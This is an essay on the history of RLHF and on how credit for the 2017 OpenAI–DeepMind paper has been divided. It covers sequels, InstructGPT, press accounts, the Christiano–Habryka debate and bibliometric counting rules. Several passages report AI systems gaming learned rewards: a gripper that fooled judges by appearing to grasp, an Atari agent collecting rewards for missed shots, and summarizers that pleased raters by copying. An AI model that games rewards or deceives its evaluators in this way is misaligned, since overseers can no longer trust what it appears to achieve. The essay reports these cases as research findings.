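Each laboratory credited the other near the end of its announcement. OpenAI named Leike, Martic and Legg as its collaborators at DeepMind. In DeepMind's post, Leike and colleagues listed all six authors with their employers and linked to OpenAI's post.

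OpenAI's post lists Ray in place of Brown, although DeepMind credited Brown for work he did at OpenAI. Anyone who read only OpenAI's post would therefore get the list of authors wrong. Ray may have worked on the research, or he may only have helped with the announcement.

The two posts also differ in emphasis. Leike and his co-authors began with how AI might help with climate change and healthcare, and they stressed that people with no technical experience could teach the system. OpenAI's authors began with the danger of getting a goal slightly wrong and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs on the safety team. Both laboratories presented the paper as safety research and expected to keep working together. Leike and his colleagues described the paper as the first results of the collaboration, and OpenAI said the two organisations planned to continue on topics related to long-term AI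 safety.

DeepMind's authors reported the failures on Q\*bert and Breakout and the endless Pong rally. OpenAI's authors mentioned none of these. They reported other failures and used Breakout as an example of success, because the agent had learned to anticipate rewards.

OpenAI instead reported the gripper that fooled the people judging it by only appearing to grasp the object. Further comparisons can correct the Pong agent, but they would not have corrected the gripper, because people would have kept rewarding the false grasp.

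### How outsiders assigned credit

Press coverage began on 13 June. The headline of The Register's article, *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, credits both laboratories, but the article quotes only Amodei and OpenAI's post. Amodei told the reporter that people might teach an agent faster if they could use language or point to the part of the screen that showed good behaviour. The article does not mention that DeepMind's authors had also suggested feedback in natural language.

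Someone shared the paper on an online forum under a title that credited it to OpenAI. A commenter pointed out that DeepMind had also been involved. The poster agreed, explained that the title had been getting long, and added Legg's name.

These two examples show how credit can shift towards one laboratory for reasons unrelated to the work, though they can't establish how most people saw the paper. Reporters quote whoever answers their questions, and people writing short titles leave out names. Anyone who refers to the paper by its first author alone also names someone from OpenAI.

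Two of the NIPS reviewers saw little new in the method of Christiano and colleagues. One of them named a 2016 paper by Christian Wirth and others as similar, and was unenthusiastic about a contribution that consisted of adding a neural network and moving to harder environments. If these two reviewers were right, OpenAI and DeepMind had less credit to divide than the announcements suggested.

The reviewer who recommended acceptance predicted that the paper would get a lot of attention. The reviewer also asked how closely the learned reward matched the true one, and suspected that people were judging something other than reward. A person may prefer a clip because it ends with the agent in a promising position, even if the agent hasn't scored yet.

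### The joint sequel

Researchers at the two laboratories took up that question, among others, in a second joint paper in 2018. Ibarz and colleagues describe the 2017 paper as the direct predecessor of their own. Four of the 2018 paper's six authors worked at DeepMind (Borja Ibarz, Leike, Tobias Pohlen and Legg) and two at OpenAI (Geoffrey Irving and Amodei). Christiano, Brown and Martic were not authors, although the authors thank Martic for feedback and discussions.

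"Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari" (2018) addressed two weaknesses of learning from comparisons. An agent that starts by acting at random may never reach the interesting parts of a game, so its clips give people little to choose between. Comparisons also convey information slowly. Each choice between two clips supplies about one bit, so a person provides only a few hundred bits an hour.

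Ibarz and colleagues therefore added demonstrations. An expert game tester played each game, and the agent learned from the recordings before anyone compared clips. They used an existing algorithm, deep Q-learning from demonstrations, which extends the DQN algorithm from the 2015 Atari paper that Legg co-wrote. A DQN agent estimates the total reward it can expect after each possible action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. The extended version also penalises the agent during training unless it rates the expert's action above the others by a set margin. The agent therefore first imitates the expert, then uses the learned reward to improve.

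The demonstrations could also supply comparisons without human effort. In some experiments, a program paired clips of the expert with clips of the agent from before the main training and always marked the expert's clip as better.

With about 1,000 comparisons, the combined method beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games. The agents did better than the human expert on Pong and Enduro. On Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons outperformed one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where a player must explore for a long time before scoring, the agent learned nothing from comparisons alone. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of play.

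Most of these experiments used synthetic comparisons. When people made the comparisons, they sometimes tried to help the agent explore by preferring clips in which it moved in a particular direction. But the agent then got stuck repeating fruitless behaviour in what the researchers called "reward pits", places where the reward model now gave it high rewards.

Ibarz and colleagues plotted the reward model's predictions against the true game rewards to see how well it had learned the goal. The two agreed reasonably well in most games when the comparisons were synthetic. When people made the comparisons, the two diverged in Montezuma's Revenge, partly because people treated the character's death as bad, while the game deducts no points for it. This supports the NIPS reviewer's suspicion, because a character who has just died is in a worse position even if the score hasn't changed.

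The sequel is evidence that DeepMind's researchers could do more than advise. By 2018, a team made up mostly of DeepMind researchers was running the whole method with a different RL algorithm from DeepMind's Atari work. But they could have learned how to do this from the first project, so the sequel doesn't show that they built the 2017 system.

### DeepMind's plan for reward modeling

The DeepMind authors also set out their own research programme that year in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), which discussed how to create agents that behave as their users intend. All three of the 2017 paper's DeepMind authors worked on it, and nobody from OpenAI did. David Krueger, who had worked with Leike on agents that take a penalty to see their rewards, contributed during an internship at DeepMind.

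They called the general approach of the 2017 paper "reward modeling". Their plan assumes that a neural network can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption fails for a yes-or-no question, since someone who can't answer it can't tell whether the answer is right. They argue that it holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write.

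People can't directly judge every result, however. A person would need days to read a novel before rating it, and few people could assess the design of a company's computer network. For such tasks, the authors proposed recursive reward modeling. A developer first trains simpler agents with ordinary reward modeling, then uses them to help people judge a more capable agent. For a novel, one assistant might summarise the plot, another check the grammar, and another describe how the characters develop. The user rates the novel with this help, and the ratings train the agent that writes novels. That agent could in turn help people judge work on a harder task.

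Each stage depends on the one before it, so a mistake by an early assistant could lead to larger mistakes later. Leike and his co-authors left open whether training could keep these errors from accumulating. Their paper proposed a plan and reported no new experiments, and they warned that the plan might not succeed.

Some of the paper's ideas came from OpenAI, though the byline lists no one from there. Leike and colleagues describe recursive reward modeling as a form of Christiano's iterated amplification. They also credit Irving and his co-authors with an analogy to complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. For many mathematical problems, checking a proposed solution is thought to be much easier than finding one, and the DeepMind authors hoped that judging an agent's work would likewise be easier than doing it.

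Leike was still working on this plan at the end of 2019. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019), he said he led DeepMind's agent alignment team, one of three groups working on the technical safety of very capable AI. The team had been building prototypes for several years to find out where they failed. In one case, an agent playing the Atari game Hero earned points by shooting spiders. It learned to stand close to a spider, start to shoot, and turn away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a hit and gave the reward anyway. Because the spider survived, the agent could do it again.

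Leike argued that researchers needed methods that would work for agents, not only for systems that answer questions. His goal was an agent that could do most of what a person can do with a mouse and keyboard. His interviewer, Lucas Perry, listed other organisations working on alignment and said OpenAI was "doing its own thing that I'm less clear on". Perry followed the field closely, and two and a half years after the joint announcements he thought of the two laboratories as having separate programmes.

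### OpenAI turns to language

By then OpenAI's researchers had moved from games to text. According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano wanted to try the method on language models, which learn to predict the next piece of a text, as soon as the 2017 project was done. In mid-2017 Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him build a prototype using an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads text one piece at a time. The transformer, the design behind later models such as GPT-3, was not yet available. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up.

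Christiano had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but he says his schedule was about two and a half times too optimistic. Irving, who joined OpenAI in mid-2017, was even more convinced that language was the most important area to study, and in 2018 he started a larger team to work on it. The team had to build much of its own infrastructure because OpenAI was developing the language model GPT-2 at the same time.

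#### Learning style from 5,000 comparisons

The team's first result was a paper by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The policy was now a version of GPT-2 with 774 million adjustable numbers, called parameters, and each action was the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word). People read the beginning of a text with four possible continuations and picked the best one. If the reward model gives the continuations the scores r₀, r₁, r₂ and r₃, the probability that a person picks continuation b is

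P(b) = exp(r_b) / (exp(r₀) + exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃))

This is the 2017 formula with four options instead of two. In 2017 the reward model scored every step and a program added up the scores, but here it gave one score to the whole text. This reward model also began as a copy of GPT-2, so it already had a good deal of information about language, whereas the Atari reward model learned from scratch.

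The new method also needed to stop the model from drifting into nonsense. Suppose people prefer cheerful continuations. A model that cares only about the learned reward might repeat cheerful words without writing sentences. Ziegler and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

reward = r − β × log(π / ρ)

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives the text, ρ is the probability that the original model gives it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the model being trained is 100 times as likely as the original to write some text, log(π / ρ) is about 4.6, so the reward falls by about 4.6β. On average, the penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

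The penalty keeps the text coherent and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained to score. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and others, so this part of the modern method did not originate in the 2017 paper either.

For two writing styles, cheerful and vividly descriptive, 5,000 comparisons were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original model's 86 percent of the time. Contractors had made slightly more comparisons than that for a single Atari game in 2017.

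Summarization was harder. After 60,000 comparisons, the models were what the researchers called "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the article and skipped irrelevant introductions. The contractors preferred these summaries even to human-written ones, but they may have been using copying as a quick sign of accuracy. When choosing the best of four summaries, they picked the same one as the researchers only 46 percent of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60 percent of the time. As with the gripper in 2017, the system had learned to satisfy the people judging it without fully doing what the researchers wanted.

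#### Better summaries and much higher costs

Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over the team. Its next paper, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), dealt with the mismatch between contractors and researchers mostly through better management. The researchers gave contractors detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and regularly told them how they were doing. When choosing between two summaries, contractors then agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other.

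John Schulman, who had created the RL algorithm that the team used, likewise later said on Chauhan's podcast about RL that the quality of human data often matters more than algorithmic details. People who design and supervise labelling may therefore deserve more credit than authors usually give them.

People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43 percent. Some of the advantage came from the feedback-trained models writing longer summaries. Length explained about a third of the gap for a feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters.

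The researchers also tested what happens when a model is optimized too strongly for the learned reward. Summaries improved under a strong penalty for moving away from the original model, but when the penalty was weak, people liked the summaries less even as the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually, a higher predicted reward meant a worse summary. Ibarz and colleagues had found the same pattern in Atari games when they froze the reward model.

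Collecting comparisons throughout training was an important part of the 2017 method, because agents did badly when people stopped comparing clips early. At OpenAI, Stiennon and colleagues instead collected comparisons in large batches and retrained their models between batches. The KL penalty made this safer, since a model that stays close to its starting point is less likely to write something that the reward model can't judge.

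The language work took far more computation and human labor than the 2017 experiments. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter model with RL took about 320 days of graphics processor time, compared with about one day for an Atari run in 2017. Contractors spent thousands of hours on about 65,000 comparisons, but only roughly 43 hours on all the 2017 benchmarks. The team also started from large language models that other OpenAI staff, including Brown, had trained. Most university groups lacked the resources for this work, though not for the 2017 Atari experiments. OpenAI therefore has a much stronger claim to credit for supplying resources to the language work than either laboratory has for the original paper.

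#### InstructGPT

Some of Christiano's team then started to apply the results to OpenAI's products, an effort that Ryan Lowe eventually led. It produced InstructGPT, a set of models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained to carry out written requests. The training had three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to a range of requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them.
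2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same request, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings.
3. The language model trained with RL to write answers that the reward model scored highly.

Most of the requests came from users of OpenAI's models and covered many tasks, such as writing stories, brainstorming and answering questions. This range of tasks was the main advance on the earlier language papers, which had taught a model one task at a time. The 40 contractors who supplied the human data preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time.

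Training on feedback had also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as translating from French. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced this decline by continuing to train the model on ordinary text during the RL stage. InstructGPT still made simple mistakes, and it was no less biased than GPT-3 on the tests they used. They also noted that the preferences it had learned were mostly those of their contractors and researchers.

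InstructGPT resembles the 2018 Atari sequel as well as the 2017 paper, because InstructGPT and the sequel both trained a system to imitate people before improving it through comparisons. This similarity doesn't make the sequel InstructGPT's source, since Ouyang and colleagues say they followed the two earlier OpenAI language papers. Ibarz and colleagues also note that a version of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo had already learned from human games before training with RL.

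### How the later papers credited 2017

OpenAI researchers did not always treat the 2017 paper as the origin of their method. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues placed it in "a related line of research" on agents in simulated environments. They traced reward modeling to older work on ranking search results, and cited DeepMind's 2018 research plan when they first mentioned learning a reward. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues wrote that RLHF was originally developed for simple robots and Atari games, citing the 2017 paper and its joint sequel.

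Both descriptions are reasonable. A researcher who sees the method as fitting scores to comparisons will trace it to statistics and search engines, while one who sees it as training a deep RL agent on those scores will start with 2017. But the change shows that beginning the history with the 2017 paper was partly a choice by later authors.

The bylines of these papers also show how the original group divided:

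| Paper | Where the authors worked | Authors of the 2017 paper | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | OpenAI and DeepMind | All six | Robots and Atari |
| Ibarz and colleagues | DeepMind (four), OpenAI (two) | Leike, Legg, Amodei | Atari with demonstrations |
| Leike and colleagues (2018) | DeepMind, with an intern from the Mila institute | Leike, Martic, Legg | A research plan for agents |
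| Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | Christiano, Brown, Amodei | Writing style and summaries |
| Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI | Christiano, Amodei | Summaries |
| Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI | Christiano, Leike | Following instructions |

All three of the original DeepMind authors are on the 2018 plan, and all three people who did the 2017 work at OpenAI are on the first language paper. This is good evidence that OpenAI led the move to language models described here. It is much weaker evidence about the 2017 contributions, since a laboratory can take a joint method in a new direction without having contributed more to it.

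Some later papers also describe roles more fully than the 2017 paper does. Stiennon and colleagues identify Christiano as team lead and say that they randomised the order of the first four authors. Ouyang and colleagues mark the primary authors and name Leike and Lowe as team leads. They also list Ray, whose role in 2017 is unclear, as an author, so Ray did contribute to InstructGPT.

### The authors change laboratories

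The last row of the table includes Leike because he had changed employers. Filan recounts in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* that Leike spent four years at DeepMind working on RLHF and recursive reward modeling before he joined OpenAI in early 2021. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of that year to return to theoretical research, and Leike took over his team. Leike was one of the two team leads on OpenAI's InstructGPT, and he had learned much of what he knew about the method at DeepMind.

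OpenAI's papers on style and summaries both came out before Leike arrived, so his move can't explain its earlier success with language. Irving also took expertise from OpenAI to DeepMind. He had started OpenAI's language team and helped write the joint Atari sequel. Stiennon and colleagues thank him for guidance on early versions of their project.

The conference version of the 2017 paper lists Brown under Google Brain, but he was back at OpenAI by the time of the 2019 language paper. He was then the first author of the paper that introduced GPT-3, which OpenAI used to make InstructGPT. His largest contribution to InstructGPT may therefore have been his work on GPT-3.

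Amodei and Brown later left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, a rival AI company that Amodei runs. Leike joined them there in 2024. Christiano went to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, which Ouyang and colleagues list as his affiliation in 2022. Legg stayed at DeepMind, and Martic was still there when he co-wrote the 2018 research plan.

After Leike left, OpenAI employed none of the paper's six authors. Anthropic, which did not exist in 2017, employed three of them. Two had worked on the paper at OpenAI and one at DeepMind.

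## Claims of credit made since 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. By January it had about 100 million monthly users, according to a bank's estimate quoted in a comment on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Journalists and podcasters now had a reason to explain RLHF to the public and name someone responsible for it, and both TIME and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel named Christiano.

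### Architect and inventor

In 2023 TIME described Christiano as one of the "principal architects" of RLHF. This implies there were others, but TIME didn't name any. The description is fair, since he was first author of the 2017 paper and later led OpenAI's work on summaries.

However, the method TIME describes just before this differs somewhat from the one in the 2017 paper. In TIME's version, people rank an AI system's responses by helpfulness, which is close to how OpenAI trained InstructGPT. A reader could easily conclude that Christiano was a main designer of the training behind today's chat assistants. He co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, but Leike and Ryan Lowe led that team.

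The claim is stronger in a podcast episode from the same year. In *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Patel introduces Christiano as the former leader of OpenAI's language model alignment team, where he "led the invention" of RLHF. The episode's summary and one segment title go further and credit the invention to him alone. The summary asks whether he regrets inventing RLHF, and the segment is called "How Paul invented RLHF".

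Patel's introduction also gets the order of events wrong, whether "RLHF" means the 2017 method or the version for language models. The 2017 paper came out before that team existed. Christiano took over the team only after its founder, Geoffrey Irving, had left, and by then it had already produced its first results with language models.

An introduction to a three-hour conversation isn't meant as history, since hosts describe guests by whatever makes them interesting. When Wiblin introduced Leike on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year, he mentioned Leike's doctorate, his time at DeepMind and his job as head of alignment at OpenAI, but not the 2017 paper, although Leike is its second author. Leike was there to discuss a new project on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and early in the interview he explained why he expected RLHF to be inadequate for them. A listener who heard both introductions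 would get a lopsided idea of who wrote the paper, though neither host said anything about how the authors divided the work.

A blog post on the MIT Media Lab's alumni site, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, makes the joint 2017 paper look like the first step in an OpenAI project because it leaves out papers from 2018. The post calls OpenAI's InstructGPT the culmination of a series of papers from 2017, 2019 and 2021. This is reasonable as a history of InstructGPT, which built on OpenAI's earlier language papers. But in 2018 a mostly DeepMind team published the Atari sequel, and DeepMind's researchers set out their plan for reward modeling.

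These accounts use one word, "RLHF", for work that different people did at different times:

| Stage | Christiano's part | Others with a claim |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of learning goals from human judgments | Wrote about it from 2015 | Knox and Stone, the French and Oregon State groups, and, by Leike's account, Leike and Amodei |
| The 2017 experiments with deep RL | First author | The five other authors and the contractors |
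| Early work on language models, 2017 to 2020 | Built a prototype, later led the team | Radford, Irving, Ziegler, Stiennon and their co-authors |
| InstructGPT | Co-author | Ouyang, Lowe, Leike and their co-authors |

Christiano is the only one of the six authors with a documented part in every row, which helps explain why people name him, but his part differs from row to row. He was first author of the 2017 paper. Saying that he invented RLHF also credits him with the work in the first row, where university researchers had published before he wrote anything on the subject. When people use "RLHF" to mean the training behind ChatGPT, the claim credits him with the work in the last row as well.

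### Christiano's own account

Christiano is more careful about credit than the people who introduce him. When TIME asked how RLHF developed, he said that before his time at OpenAI he had been thinking about how to align AI systems with what people want, and that RLHF seemed to him "a very early and natural step". He said other researchers had separately worked on learning values from humans, usually in much simpler settings. He mentioned a community, especially in robotics, that studied how to learn reward functions for tasks that are hard to specify.

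He then described the first project at OpenAI, followed by the move to language models, which he dated to around the time OpenAI trained GPT-1, the first model in the GPT series, or a little before. His answer therefore separates the idea, the 2017 demonstration and the later use in language models.

Patel described RLHF to Christiano as theoretical research that had ended up in a product used by millions, and asked how others could find similar problems. Christiano was reluctant to draw such a lesson. He said RLHF was very simple compared with many things and a natural thing for people to do. He thought it would have happened at some point, so his work was "mostly a case of acceleration". By contrast, he considered his current theoretical research strange and difficult enough that it might never happen without a deliberate effort.

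This may be modesty, but Christiano also had something to gain from it, because if RLHF would have arrived anyway, he deserves less blame for it as well as less credit. Some people in AI safety blame the inventor of RLHF because they think it did harm by making AI systems more useful and profitable, which attracted money and sped up the development of dangerous systems. Patel's question about regret reflects this view.

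Christiano hasn't used the argument to claim that his work made no difference. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* argued that if other people would have developed RLHF without any concern for safety, the work on it must have had no net effect. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that this is the main effect of most work in science and engineering.

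In a footnote added long after he published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano guesses that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 made him one of the 100 people who had done most to speed up AI, but not one of the top ten. He thinks that work may have brought powerful AI forward by a few days. He calls these wild guesses, and they cover his part in training early language models as well as RLHF, so they can't be used to estimate the effect of the 2017 paper.

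### Earlier roots, and the people who gave the feedback

In 2023, Nathan Lambert, who has written a textbook on RLHF, published a history of the method with Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Tom Zick. It traces RLHF back further than the work of the robotics researchers Christiano mentioned, to attempts by philosophers and economists to define and measure preferences.

A history like this is a good answer to the claim that one person or laboratory invented RLHF from nothing. It is less useful for judging the 2017 paper, because combining older methods still took work. The formula that turns comparisons into scores dates from 1952, but no one used it to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip until 2017, after a great deal of other research. The French and Oregon State papers are stronger evidence against a claim of sole invention, because those researchers had already built working systems that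 learned behaviour from comparisons.

The journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* (2025) is a critical account of OpenAI. In an interview with Scientific American, *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI*, she talks about the workers whose labour made chatbots fit for the public. Some workers had to read some of the worst material on the internet, along with similar material that OpenAI's own models had generated, and suffered psychological harm like that of social media moderators. She distinguishes this group from the tens of thousands of people whom, she says, companies now use to provide feedback for RLHF.

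Hao's account is about commercial chatbots, and no similar harm is recorded for the 2017 project, whose contractors watched video games and simulated robots. But RLHF depends on human judgments at any scale, and public claims of invention leave out the people who supply those judgments. The 2017 paper credited them better than many later descriptions of it do, since it thanked four of its contractors by name.

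### The dispute over whether RLHF would have arrived anyway

Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* in January 2023, less than two months after ChatGPT's release. In it he argued that RLHF was not yet very important commercially, because training a model to imitate good answers works nearly as well. He also thought that as RLHF's commercial value grew, it was increasingly certain that somebody would have developed it.

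A commenter on LessWrong replied that he was "very confused" by this so soon after ChatGPT's success. He was almost certainly Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum. Christiano's footnote refers to "Oliver's comments" and describes a disagreement that matches this one.

Habryka claimed that RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and so deserved most of the credit for ChatGPT's success. He compared the effect of that success to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI. He also claimed that RLHF had not been inevitable, because no other lab focused on AI capabilities had set up its own RLHF pipeline in the year and a half he counted between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. (The gap was actually about two and a half years, which helps his argument.) He excluded Anthropic because so many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

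#### How much RLHF added to ChatGPT

Christiano disagreed that RLHF explained ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained one version of GPT-3.5, the successor to GPT-3, to imitate answers that people had rated highly, and a later version with a reward model and RL. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the later version was only modestly better. He thought ChatGPT succeeded mainly because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to use, and because the public hadn't realised how good language models had become.

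Another commenter had tried conversing with the earlier version and was unimpressed, but thought ChatGPT seemed much better on the day it came out. The commenter acknowledged that poor prompts might have caused the earlier results.

Habryka later offered Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a test case. It behaved so badly that he called it "economically unviable", and he had read speculation that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. If so, he argued, RLHF was what made a chatbot commercially viable. Another participant blamed poor training instead. Sydney often repeated itself, a fault that this participant said was absent from the earlier GPT-3.5 version and from LaMDA, Google's conversational model, neither of which had used RLHF. The example is weak evidence because no one in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

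This disagreement is partly about what counts as RLHF. One commenter pointed out that some people use the term only for RL against a reward model, while others include any training that rewards a model for answers people liked. By the broader definition, even the earlier GPT-3.5 version used RLHF. The distinction matters for the 2017 paper because its method used both a reward model and an RL algorithm. If imitating highly rated answers works nearly as well, a company could have made a good chatbot with much less of what the paper demonstrated.

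Habryka and Christiano disagreed less about the $10 billion figure than it first seemed. Habryka estimated total investment in AI at between $200 billion and $500 billion, so an extra $10 billion would increase it by 2 to 5 percent. Christiano said he could probably accept that. He guessed that very powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka thought the difference was closer to eight to sixteen weeks. Both estimates concern only the release of ChatGPT, which came more than five years after the 2017 paper, and most of the decisions behind that release had nothing to do with the paper.

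#### Who else would have done it

Asked whether RLHF was inevitable, Christiano said it "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He said that he and his colleagues had worked on it before it mattered commercially, and that someone else would have done so once it did. His example was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman already worked on RL and had turned to language models because of GPT-3's success, so Christiano expected that he would have developed RLHF or something equally good.

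Habryka was unimpressed. He thought Schulman also cared about safety, and might not have pursued RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted to see teams at organisations that Christiano had not influenced. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have decided against RLHF, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

Schulman worked at OpenAI, so even if Christiano is right about him, the example suggests only that OpenAI might have managed without Christiano, not that another laboratory would have taken OpenAI's place.

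But Habryka's claim about other laboratories was too strong. *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF*, an MIT paper from June 2023, lists DeepMind's Sparrow with ChatGPT and Claude as the chatbots that had brought RLHF to public attention. DeepMind presented Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. Sparrow was a research system rather than a product, but DeepMind must have had the means to train a chatbot with RLHF by then.

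Habryka could reply that DeepMind was no more independent than Anthropic, since half of the 2017 authors had worked at DeepMind and Irving had since moved there from OpenAI. That is a fair point about Christiano's influence, but it makes the test very hard to pass, because the laboratories most likely to use RLHF were those whose researchers had helped develop it.

Google's LaMDA is a better test. It was a strong conversational model, and Google had the staff and computers to use RLHF on it, but was still not doing so in early 2022. This supports Habryka's view that RLHF was not spreading by itself. It also fits Christiano's view that companies had little reason to use RLHF until chatbots became valuable. The two explanations are hard to tell apart because ChatGPT changed every company's incentives at once.

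Christiano conceded to his critics that safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on other problems. He considered this the most convincing argument that the early work had mattered less than he hoped. He had wanted RLHF early so that safety researchers could move on to more ambitious methods, but most of those methods did not work well with models of GPT-3's generation. He had expected interesting results from models about a hundred times smaller than those that turned out to be necessary.

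### The evidence about the 2017 paper in particular

Habryka's evidence concerns what companies did after GPT-3, when anyone could already read the 2017 paper and download OpenAI's RL-Teacher software. A laboratory without an RLHF pipeline in 2022 had failed to adopt a published method, which doesn't show that nobody else would have published it. If anything, slow adoption suggests that the 2017 demonstration was not enough to produce RLHF for chatbots, and that much of the credit for it belongs to the people who spent the next five years adapting the method to language.

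Christiano's argument from commercial pressure doesn't apply to 2017 either, when no company was losing money because it couldn't train simulated robots to do tasks such as backflips. The research of the time is better evidence for his view. University groups already had the basic method, other teams were learning rewards with deep networks, and the experiments were cheap, so someone would probably have combined deep RL with human comparisons within a few years.

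Christiano remembers doubts about human feedback, and Matthew Rahtz had trouble reproducing the system. Both suggest that progress might otherwise have been slower, and avoiding such a delay is all Christiano means by acceleration.

A similar paper from a university might not have had the same consequences, though, because Christiano and his colleagues could go straight on to language models at OpenAI, which would soon build GPT-2 and GPT-3. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano counts practical experience among the benefits of the early work, because people who have put one idea into practice are better at judging and building the next. OpenAI gained the most from that experience, but Leike brought some of it from DeepMind.

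## What different rules for dividing credit give each laboratory

People who argue about who invented RLHF rarely explain how they would divide the credit. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has formal rules for this because universities and funders want to compare departments and countries. Most of these rules favour OpenAI for the 2017 paper, but its share depends heavily on the rule and on how one counts Tom Brown's affiliation.

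### Counting the names

Full counting gives every participant credit for the whole paper. OpenAI and DeepMind each get one paper, so a single paper is counted twice. Hagen, in *Harmonic Allocation of Authorship Credit*, calls this an inflationary bias. Full counting is sensible for finding how many papers a laboratory took part in, but it doesn't divide the credit between laboratories.

Equal fractional counting divides a paper's credit equally among its authors. Six people wrote the 2017 paper, three at each laboratory, so each laboratory gets half. Donner and Vincent-Lamarre (2025), in *Almost Always Unequal*, trace this rule to a 1966 paper by Price and Beaver and describe it as something of an unofficial standard among specialists. Hagen objects that equal shares benefit secondary authors at the expense of the main ones.

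Donner and Vincent-Lamarre tested the rule with data from two Canadian award programmes for young researchers. Applicants had to estimate their share of the work on each of their papers, to within ten percentage points. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79 percent on average and second authors claimed 49 percent. These claims total 128 percent, so applicants overestimated their own work, but the gap between first and second authors is too large for equal shares to describe the work well. On papers with three authors, the average claims were 50, 26 and 24 percent after rescaling to total 100.

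Other rules give more credit to authors nearer the front of the list. Harmonic counting, which Hodge and Greenberg proposed in 1981 and Hagen revived in 2008, gives the first author a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on. Dividing each weight by their total makes the shares add up to one. For six authors the total is

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 = 2.45

OpenAI's authors are first, third and sixth on the 2017 paper, and DeepMind's are second, fourth and fifth:

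OpenAI = (1 + 1/3 + 1/6) / 2.45 = 1.5 / 2.45 = 0.61

DeepMind = (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/5) / 2.45 = 0.95 / 2.45 = 0.39

Most of the difference comes from Christiano. As first author he gets 41 percent, slightly more than DeepMind's three authors together.

The weights can also fall in equal steps, from 6 for the first author to 1 for the last. This method, called arithmetic counting, gives OpenAI 11/21, or 52 percent. In geometric counting, each author gets half as much as the one before, so the weights are 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and OpenAI gets 41/63, or 65 percent. German medical faculties often use a "rule of thirds" to distribute money for publications. The first and last authors get a third each and the other four split the remaining third equally, so OpenAI gets 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/12, or 75 percent.

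The crudest rules give all the credit to one author. The first author, Christiano, and the last author, Amodei, both worked at OpenAI, so crediting either one alone gives OpenAI all the credit.

### Whether author order means anything here

These calculations would be useless in fields that list authors alphabetically. In alphabetical order, the six names would have begun with Amodei, Brown and Christiano, and harmonic counting would have given OpenAI 75 percent because of its researchers' surnames.

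The 2017 paper's author order isn't alphabetical, and it fits the usual convention of putting the main contributor first and a senior colleague last. *The misleading narrative of the canonical faculty productivity trajectory* (2016) found that theoretical computer science conferences tend to use alphabetical order, while AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, does not. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) treats the last author as the project leader and estimates that only 1.58 percent of the papers it covers listed their authors alphabetically on purpose.

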